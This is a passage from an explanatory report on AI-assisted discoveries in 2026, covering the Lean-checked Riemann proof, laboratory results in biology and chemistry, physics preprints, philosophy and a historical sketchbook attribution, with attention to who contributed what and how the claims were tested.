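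Alpöge is the only witness to most of this, and he works for Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before he published. He made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it (Mint 2026, from the Associated Press). In the note he rejects the cynical reading of the timing. He also admits that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. This lends some support to his account of the division of labour, because he is unlikely to have supplied detailed steps in areas he did not know well.

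### The Lean check

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. He later explained that the figure of 250,000 pages, which many reports gave as the length of a written version, was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He said of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got the same export, a plain record of the proof that cannot execute hidden code. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, ran their checks on that export. Two tools confirmed that the main theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept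 a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The communities certified only Riemann's original hypothesis, but the code also contains four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, tested all five theorems on computers at the University of Waterloo. Every module compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted each one. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rely on and found no errors.

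Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n, where log is the natural logarithm. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It involves no complex numbers or zeta function, so a reader can more easily judge whether the formal statement means what it should.

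On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it the next day. An error in the translation or in every kernel is still conceivable, but the evidence that the proof is correct is stronger than it is for most published proofs.

### Explanation and the prize

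A correct proof is less useful to mathematicians if nobody understands it. Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof that mathematicians understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Rubinstein has started writing an explanation with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November covers only the zeta function. In it, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two other estimates. He proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces the bound to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which he fully proves there. Readers can therefore follow part of the argument but have to rely on the Lean code for the rest. No journal had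 published a complete account by early December.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Since nobody had published the Riemann proof in a journal by December 2026, the institute could not consider a prize before the end of 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". Asked whether Alpöge could receive the money, he told the BBC, "We haven't decided", as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

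### Who supplied what

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | OpenAI's researchers, after a rumour | Alpöge |
| Approach | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method; researchers suggested the versions with a force | Stepanov's method; Alpöge chose the setting |
| Decisive steps | Agents, with ideas shared between groups | Mostly Claude, according to Alpöge |
| Checking | GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean proof; outside mathematicians examined it | Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean proof; many volunteers checked it |
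| Explanation | OpenAI's written proof, which differs from the code | Rubinstein's unfinished draft, written with three models |

The Riemann proof has stronger evidence of correctness, but the origin of the ideas is hard to trace in both proofs. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents left millions of messages that could show where each idea first appeared, but outsiders have mainly the company's summary. For Riemann, they depend on a short note from one participant. According to the available accounts of both proofs, models supplied most of the difficult mathematics, and nobody has named a person who supplied the decisive steps.

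The risk that a problem was picked afterwards because it turned out to be easy is smaller for the Riemann hypothesis than for most results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, noted in remarks reproduced by thezvi that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI, so Anthropic can't be accused of choosing it that way. Terence Tao had said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date.

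People steered the models in both proofs, so neither shows what a model would discover on its own. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, moved agents to the promising one and arranged for groups to share ideas. Alpöge, a professional number theorist, recognised which toy problem mattered. Measuring how much this steering contributed would require running the same models again without it.

An earlier attempt with Claude, which Anthropic described in August, is the closest thing to such a test. Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new result about the zeta function, wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Three months later, with Alpöge's guidance, it helped to prove the full hypothesis. The comparison doesn't show how much his guidance helped, because he also used an unreleased version of Claude and could build on OpenAI's October results.

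## What have they found in biology, chemistry and physics?

Claims in biology, chemistry and physics have to be checked with experiments and calculations, because these fields have nothing like Lean. The results companies and universities have announced since early 2025 are smaller than those in mathematics, and several have been through only one round of tests.

### The phage hypothesis

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist types in a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system ranks the remaining hypotheses in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question that his laboratory had already answered in work it had not yet published.

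Penadés wanted to know how nearly identical stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, got into quite different species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The spread of cf-PICIs was puzzling because a tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria.

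A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. The heads leave the cell and join tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species receives the DNA. After two days the co-scientist returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from phages that infect different species, and the laboratory's experiments had already shown this.

The mechanism is well established. *Cell* published the peer-reviewed experiments in 2025, along with a companion paper on the AI's hypothesis. The model's originality is more doubtful. Penadés and his colleagues had reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that they had given that paper to the co-scientist. In 2023 they thought the elements could only take tails from phages in the same cell, and the model's contribution was to drop that restriction. Penadés told the magazine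 that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

This is the sort of connection Patel had asked for, but it required only a small inference, and people had made it first. The question also helped the model, because it stated that the elements cross between species and included the most relevant paper.

The co-scientist's proposals for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, had a similar weakness. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford used laboratory-grown human liver tissue to test drugs that the system had suggested. One, the cancer drug vorinostat, reduced the signs of scarring, and the group published the result in *Advanced Science* in 2025. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the suggested drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to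 individual researchers in May 2026, so other groups can now test it themselves.

### Ripasudil and silmitasertib

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described a system called Robin in May 2025. Robin's agents search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the data, while people do the laboratory work. The team asked it to suggest a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which the cells that support the retina fail.

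Robin proposed helping those cells engulf and digest the debris that light-sensing cells shed, and listed drugs that might do so. People tested a selection on cultured retinal cells. The best in the first round was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on, and its analysis identified ABCA1, which helps cells export fat. In a second round it proposed ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked better than Y-27632. The project took about two and a half months from idea to preprint.

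Ghareeb and colleagues, who built Robin, wrote that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. That is a narrow claim. Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration in a 2015 *Cell Reports* paper, though through immune cells rather than the digestion of debris. And once Y-27632 had worked, ripasudil was a natural drug to try next, because it also blocks ROCK and was already safe to put in people's eyes. The earlier choice to treat the disease by increasing digestion was more original.

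C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University released in October 2025, is a language model with 27 billion weights. Researchers turn each cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active, and train the model on many of these sentences. The model can predict how a drug would change a cell's list.

The team was looking for drugs to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells attack those whose fragments look abnormal. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where interferon, an immune signal, was present at a low level. They had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal. One of its strongest predictions was that silmitasertib, a cancer drug already in clinical trials, would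 work this way.

In human cells of a type absent from the model's training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, low-dose interferon alone had a modest effect, and the combination raised it by about 50%. The team found no earlier report that silmitasertib has this effect, although biologists already knew that the drug's target enzyme affects the immune system.

The test supports the model's prediction that the effect would depend on interferon, but it doesn't show that the combination shrinks a tumour. Most drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients, so ripasudil and silmitasertib are only promising candidates.

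### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier that year and that the laboratory had made its first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review, Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. For this discovery, 950 agents searched a library of millions of DNA sequences for 21 hours.

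They found a repeating pattern in the DNA around an already known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing method. CRISPR also began as a puzzling set of repeats next to some genes, but it became important only after years of experiments showed what the repeats and their enzymes do.

Several biologists objected to the comparison. One wrote in a post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The post spread widely, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed it. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

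If the Copenhagen group's account is right, people already knew about the system, whether or not they had published it, so Anthropic's claim to have found something unknown is wrong or at least weaker. A separate question is whether the group's findings reached the agents. Telling a chatbot something does not automatically put it into a later model's training data, and 950 agents searching sequence databases could have noticed the repeats on their own. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, only the company has the records that could settle this.

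The search may still have been useful, because the agents took less than a day to pick one pattern worth a closer look out of millions of sequences, a task that takes a biologist a long time. But the claim that this was a discovery is still contested.

### Two reactions from Maria

The best-documented laboratory results come from Molecule.one, a Polish company whose system, Maria, combines chemistry models with a robotic laboratory that runs reactions in millionths of a litre. In June 2026 the company and OpenAI reported that they had connected Maria to GPT-5.4 and asked for an improvement to any of several important reaction types.

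GPT-5.4 chose a difficult version of the Chan–Lam coupling, which chemists use to join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. One of the two starting materials, a boronic acid, tends to break down before it can react. The model suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to raise the yield and reduce by-products. Maria's robots tested the idea on many pairs of starting materials. According to R&D World, chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at ordinary laboratory scale. The yield rose in 11 and more than doubled in eight. A cheaper relative of TEMPO worked about as well.

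People played a considerable part in this. They wrote the prompts, including those for grading proposals, chose which proposals to test, corrected some experimental plans and helped with basic laboratory work. But according to Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, the model chose the reaction and suggested TEMPO. Repeating the reaction by hand also showed that the improvement wasn't limited to the robots' tiny volumes. Stan Jastrzębski, a co-founder of the company, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the project took three months from the first idea to a finished preprint.

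The second project took 31 days and used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the resulting preprint, written with Google DeepMind, as *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*. The company announced it on 30 November 2026.

The researchers gave the system little guidance when the project began on 2 October. They told it to look for valuable reagents that would make a new reaction possible, and to design a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step happens in the same container. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that within three days the system had proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and had made a detailed plan. When chemists delete a nitrogen atom that sits between two carbon atoms, the carbons can bond directly to each other. Many medicines contain such carbon–carbon links. Chemists could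 already delete nitrogen atoms, but making compounds with these links often takes several separate operations.

On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later. Some of the intermediate products looked promising, but the nitrogen did not move. The chemists analysed the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had predicted.

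One experiment in the plan had left out the troublesome combination, and it worked. After some checks of their own, the chemists asked the system to design a new round with a replacement ingredient and other changes. This time 37 of 96 attempts (39%) succeeded. In a final round of seven one-pot reactions, six gave the intended product. With only seven reactions, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The two rounds can't be compared directly unless their starting compounds were equally difficult.

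By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds. Inc. Russia reports that the reaction produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that its reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* names the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. The lack of matches is weak evidence that the reaction is new, since a known reaction will also produce unlisted compounds if the starting materials are unusual. The case for novelty depends more on the combination of deleting nitrogen, using a cheap reagent and working in a single container.

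The preprint also reports that the AI misread some of the papers it cited. This did limited damage in this project because experiments showed whether a reaction worked, however the AI had read the literature. Misreadings would do more harm to a claim that an idea is new, which depends on the literature alone. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the team thinks that more computing power would remove some of these faults and that the agents' methods still need work.

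The laboratory ran the reaction repeatedly with different compounds, so it is clearly real. It is promising but not yet established, because the people who tested it also invented it and nobody has shown that it works at industrial scale.

### The gluon formula

In January 2026 the Harvard theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger visited OpenAI at the invitation of his former student Alex Lupsasca, who works there. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that he brought a problem that he and his collaborators understood well enough to state clearly but had got stuck on.

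Gluons are particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists describe a collision between them with an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. According to an argument in textbooks, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest approximation, if exactly one gluon is minus and all the others are plus.

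Strominger and his colleagues had found an exception for gluons whose momenta line up in a special way. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the formulas quickly grew longer. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, identified a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in 12 hours. The physicists spent a week going through the proof and checking the calculations by hand, and published the result as *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*.

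It is unusually clear here who did what. People chose the problem, found the exception and calculated the first few cases, and the models supplied the general formula and its proof. Strominger thought his group might have found the trick the next day, or never.

Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI and so has a stake in the claim, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. The result matters mostly to specialists. The special alignment requires complex momenta, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no particle collider will measure the effect. But the formula appears to be correct, and several specialists had wanted it.

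Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, gave an even fuller account of who did what in an October 2026 preprint on chiral fermions. These are particles whose left-handed and right-handed forms respond differently to a force. Physicists often make particle theories precise by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but for about fifty years they have had trouble doing this for the weak nuclear force. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler version in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result, revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and credited Astra with leading the final proof. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, notes that Craig had apparently never written about this subject before. Woit was interested in the choice of problem and the rigorous mathematics the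 model had added, but had not tried to follow the proof in detail.

### The quantum gravity preprint

Woit was much harsher about a preprint that appeared seven weeks later. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI but listed Stanford University as his affiliation on the paper, submitted a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens.

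General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists can combine them at low energies by treating gravity as small ripples, called gravitons, on a fixed background. At higher energies this method produces infinities that the usual techniques cannot remove.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, avoids choosing a background. He takes two events, one after the other. Light spreading out from the first forms one cone and light converging on the second forms another, and together the cones enclose a region called a causal diamond. The proposal then has four steps:

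1. Solve some of Einstein's equations on the cones, which leaves only the quantities that one can choose freely.
2. Turn those quantities into quantum operators by the standard rule, in which a classical relation such as {q, p} = 1 becomes [q, p] = iħ.
3. Measure time inside the diamond by how far light travels along the first cone before it meets the second.
4. Join neighbouring diamonds by summing over every quantum state that their shared boundary could have.

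He claims that each of these sums is finite. As a test, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear. The answer is finite, but if one first expands it in powers of Newton's constant G, as physicists usually do, it becomes infinite. A simple integral shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + Gx)) = log(1 + 1/G).

The right side is finite for any positive G. If one expands in powers of G before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran's calculation is far more complicated, but the infinity would also arise from expanding too early.

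He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many quantum states, because gravitational waves change how far the light travels, so a limit on that distance also limits the waves. From this he derives the accepted formula for black hole entropy (a quarter of the surface area in natural units) and a known small correction to it. At low energies, the theory reproduces Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

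A theory of quantum gravity must agree with known results, but this agreement is weak evidence for it because rival approaches also reproduce the area formula. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists limitations that the preprint acknowledges. The preprint leaves out matter and predicts nothing that anyone can measure today. One step in its argument that states exist inside the diamond is described in a footnote as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

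Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the work does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Oppenheim has a competing theory, but that doesn't make his objections wrong. Claude's list deserves less weight until a physicist confirms its items, since models also report errors that aren't there.

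*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a separate review that makes the most specific criticism. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The reviewer objects that the preprint assumes this as an axiom of the quantum theory and doesn't prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms. The reviewer also objects that the preprint doesn't show that the quantum behaviour is independent of how the classical equations were solved in the first step. Both objections matter because solving the equations before turning them into quantum operators can give a different theory from solving them afterwards, and a finite answer is of little use if another equally good choice at the start would have changed it.

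IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". He said he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none had held up. That is a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't identify an error. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was struck by the amount of calculation, which he thought would once have taken years. His point is about speed and doesn't show that the paper is correct.

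So the proposal remains contested, and even if it succeeds, the central idea may be Chandrasekaran's. In October he had described how he works with agents on another problem. He picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that human judgement is still needed to tell whether a result is legitimate. If he worked this way here, the idea of building quantum gravity from light cones was his, and the model did much of the mathematics.

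### Separating the model from its users and tools

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Result | What the model supplied | Best test so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phage tails | A short step beyond a paper it was given | Peer-reviewed experiments, done before the model was asked | Confirmed, but people found it first |
| Ripasudil | Treatment strategy and drug | Cultured retinal cells | Promising |
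| Silmitasertib | Ranking of over 4,000 drugs | Cultured human cells | Promising |
| Enzyme system | A pattern in DNA | Disputed by specialists | Contested |
| TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling | Choice of reaction and additive | 14 reactions repeated by hand | Confirmed by its developers |
| One-pot carbon–carbon bond | Idea and most experimental plans | Six of seven final reactions | Promising |
| Gluon formula | General formula and proof | Checks by hand | Confirmed by its authors |
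| Quantum gravity | Part of the calculations and proofs | Agreement with known formulas | Contested |

In the laboratory cases, the model's tools make it harder to tell what the model itself contributed. Molecule.one says that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the chemical judgement in the October project may have come from Maria's specialised data rather than from Gemini. C2S-Scale has no such separate tool, but biologists had already narrowed the question it answered to one effect under two conditions.

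It would help to remove one component at a time, as Google DeepMind did when it tested AlphaEvolve. Researchers could give the co-scientist Penadés's question again without the 2023 paper. Maria could test a mix of proposals from Gemini, another model and human chemists, with the sources hidden from the people who select and correct the plans. That comparison would also measure how often the model's idea was better than what a chemist would have tried anyway, which the published successes don't show.

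## Is there any such result in philosophy or history?

In November 2026 a model used old documents to identify the artist of an anonymous sketchbook. Philosophy has no comparable result so far, and philosophers disagree about what would count as one. Robots can check a chemical reaction by repeating it, and historians sometimes find a document that settles a question, but no experiment can show that a theory of the mind or of justice is right.

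### What would count in philosophy

The philosopher Dan Kaufman thinks that people who look for results in philosophy misunderstand the subject. In a complaint published by Leiter (2026) in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he criticized colleagues who treat philosophy as a way to accumulate truths, so that it doesn't matter whether a person or a model finds them. He said philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia, and he compared philosophy to literature, in which it matters whose voice one is hearing. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, also argues that AI philosophy can't replace human philosophy.

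One reader of Leiter's blog answered that the question of whether matter is made of atoms used to belong to philosophy. Philosophy seems never to settle anything partly because its settled questions move to other subjects. Another reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophers accumulate more modest results by learning which arguments fail and why.

One of Jimenez-Cordero's examples is behaviourism, which in its simplest form holds that being in pain is nothing more than being disposed to wince, complain and so on. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. His objection amounts to a short argument:

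1. If behaviourism is true, nobody could be in pain without being disposed to show it.
2. Super-Spartans could be.
3. So behaviourism is false.

The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if both premises are. A logician could write it in Lean and have the kernel confirm this. But no program can check whether super-Spartans are possible, and a behaviourist may deny that they are. Anyone can also see that the counterexample contradicts the thesis as stated, but people have to judge whether the imagined case makes sense. If a model produced a new argument or counterexample, philosophers could therefore check part of it at once but would have to argue about the rest.

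A new distinction is even harder to check. Gottlob Frege distinguished what a phrase refers to from how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but an astronomer could understand both phrases without knowing that they name the same planet. Anyone can draw a new distinction, but Frege's was an achievement because philosophers have found it useful for more than a century. A good distinction from a model might therefore take decades to recognise.

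Refutations are also hard to establish. Kaufman described functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, as a "dead letter" that enthusiasm for AI had revived. Several readers replied that it had never died, and one noted that it was the most popular position in a large survey of philosophers. If specialists can't agree whether a theory this famous was refuted, they are unlikely to agree quickly that a model has refuted one.

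Formal philosophy is an exception, because logic and parts of metaphysics and the philosophy of science consist of proofs. People could check a model's proof in these areas as thoroughly as one in mathematics, although they would still have to say what it means for philosophy.

### The Dennett experiment

The best-known test of a language model in philosophy dates from 2023 and used GPT-3, which is several generations older than the models of 2026. Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained it further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model.

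Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from five answers, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and that people with no background in philosophy did about as well as chance. The researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%, according to *The Unfinishable Map*.

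The Dennett experiment tested imitation, and the model did best when it wrote what Dennett would probably have written. An original argument would have counted against it, because experts would have noticed that Dennett had never said anything like it. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, therefore goes too far in taking the result as a sign that these models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning.

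Mantic's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* proposes a test that comes closer to measuring originality. Each judge would read three ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and one from an AI, then rank them by how impressed they would be if a colleague had thought of them. The AI's idea would have to differ from existing ones at least as much as one section of the encyclopedia differs from another. It would pass with a judge if it ranked third or better. This is a low bar, since a judge who ranked the four ideas at random would pass the AI 75% of the time. The organiser would also choose the AI's most promising ideas beforehand.

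No blind comparison of this kind with a recent model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest thing is the first AI Philosophy Competition, run by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore. Entrants could submit up to three essays written mostly by AI, each with a report on how they produced it. Entries closed on 31 October, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The reports should make it easier to see what people contributed, but the contest won't directly compare the essays with human work, because all of them are mostly AI-written.

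### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. The journal lists him as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

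The article is good evidence that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close supervision. It is weaker evidence of originality, because the thesis was Goldstein's. Claude apparently developed some of the arguments, but crediting it with a discovery would require showing that a particular argument was new and was not in Goldstein's instructions.

Goldstein and the journal's editor both called the publication an experiment. Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. Readers of the political scientist Yascha Mounk had already argued in February about a paper he produced with Claude. One said Mounk had written it himself with a great deal of help, and another doubted that a model could say anything new in a complicated academic debate.

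### What the lack of a philosophical case shows

As of early December 2026, philosophers do not appear to have generally accepted any published argument, counterexample or distinction as both new and a model's own work. In July, in a discussion of Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Steinhart said of AI more broadly that it was good at combining old ideas but did not seem to be generating many deep new insights. He was thinking largely of mathematics, though, and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later.

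Philosophers may also be overlooking good arguments from models. According to the article Steinhart was discussing, Schwitzgebel, who had led the Dennett experiment, thinks journals should reject papers written by AI. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have little time, and he thinks human experts still reason better than models, so knowing that an expert chose the words is evidence that a text deserves attention. One commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human philosopher made sense and was worth the effort, but said they no longer assumed this when reading Claude's writing.

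Schwitzgebel's policy is a sensible way to choose what to read. But if many philosophers follow it, a good argument from a model will get less scrutiny than the same argument from a colleague.

Papers by people may contain other AI contributions that were not disclosed. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* argued that an author who takes a specific objection from a chatbot should credit it in a footnote, as they would a person. Few authors in any field seem to disclose that they used AI at all. A commenter on Daily Nous cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers did, or about 0.1%.

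These reasons better explain why models haven't produced a well-known distinction than why they haven't produced a well-known counterexample, because a striking counterexample can spread fast. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used two invented cases in a three-page paper to persuade most philosophers that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Jimenez-Cordero thinks models are bound to excel at this work, since much of it is trying one objection after another until one succeeds. If so, somebody should soon use a model to find a counterexample that philosophers can't ignore, whatever they think of its origin. None has appeared yet, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, since the strongest models are a few months old.

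### The sketchbook of 1808

Historians, too, expected models to be assistants at most. *The leading AI models are now very good historians* (Willison, January 2025) described tests by Benjamin Breen of the University of California, Santa Cruz. The models could transcribe 16th-century Italian handwriting, and o1 suggested useful ways to interpret quotations from the philosopher William James. That June, Gilman argued in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future* that such tools would leave historians more time for the important work of finding "archival nuggets" and putting them in context. He also quoted a study that had found the models unready for doctoral-level history.

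The sketchbook case reversed this division of labour. Yale's Beinecke Library has an unsigned album of 34 drawings and watercolours from a canoe journey in 1808, from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior and back. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had been trying to identify the artist since 2022. Thousands of people travelled that route every year, and only four of the pictures have a date and a label.

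In October 2026 Humphries got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He gave it scans of the album and a short prompt that named two possible artists. CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě* describes how the search went:

1. The model ruled out both of Humphries' candidates, because they had been elsewhere on the dates in the album.
2. It found an entry in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, which recorded that a vicomte de Chabot had left nearby Lachine for the west on 6 June 1808. This fitted a drawing of the Ottawa River dated five days later.
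3. In a collection of letters published almost a century ago, it found that John Askin junior had mentioned meeting Chabot at Fort St. Joseph, further along the route.
4. A single footnote in a 2014 dissertation, on French nobles who had fled the Revolution, led it to a travel diary by Chabot, held on microfilm at Cleveland State University.

After 22 minutes the model proposed Chabot, a French aristocrat serving in the British army, and suggested ordering a copy of the diary to test the idea. Humphries had never heard of him. In a post reproduced in Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026), Humphries writes that the diary's handwriting matched the album's captions and its itinerary matched the dated drawings. At Fort St. Joseph on 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote "I took a sketch" and described the view of the fort that appears in the album.

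The attribution is very probably correct. The handwriting match is the weaker evidence because Humphries says he is no handwriting expert, according to GeekWeek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty*. The entry about the sketch is much harder to explain as a coincidence, and it is stronger evidence because the model's output had identified Chabot and where to look before Humphries read the diary. Other historians can check this by comparing the album with the microfilm.

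Humphries later gave the same task to Claude Fable 5.2, which named the same man after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary, according to Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut*. Humphries had already published his result by then, but Claude probably didn't find the answer online, because his post discusses the diary at length and Claude missed it. The repeat suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra was not simply lucky, though it doesn't show how often models would solve similar puzzles.

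People contributed less here than in most of the scientific cases. Humphries chose the puzzle, supplied two wrong names, ordered the copies and judged whether they matched. He says he "basically acted as the research assistant". He concedes that he can't see exactly how the model reached its answer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*.

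### Whether the connection was a discovery

Ana Lucia Araujo, a historian at Howard University, objected that this was a discovery only for someone who did not know the period or its French sources. Humphries replied that Chabot's family is well known in French history, but that as far as he knew, nobody had linked Chabot to the sketchbook or cited his papers in work on the Canadian fur trade. He offered to correct the claim if anyone had.

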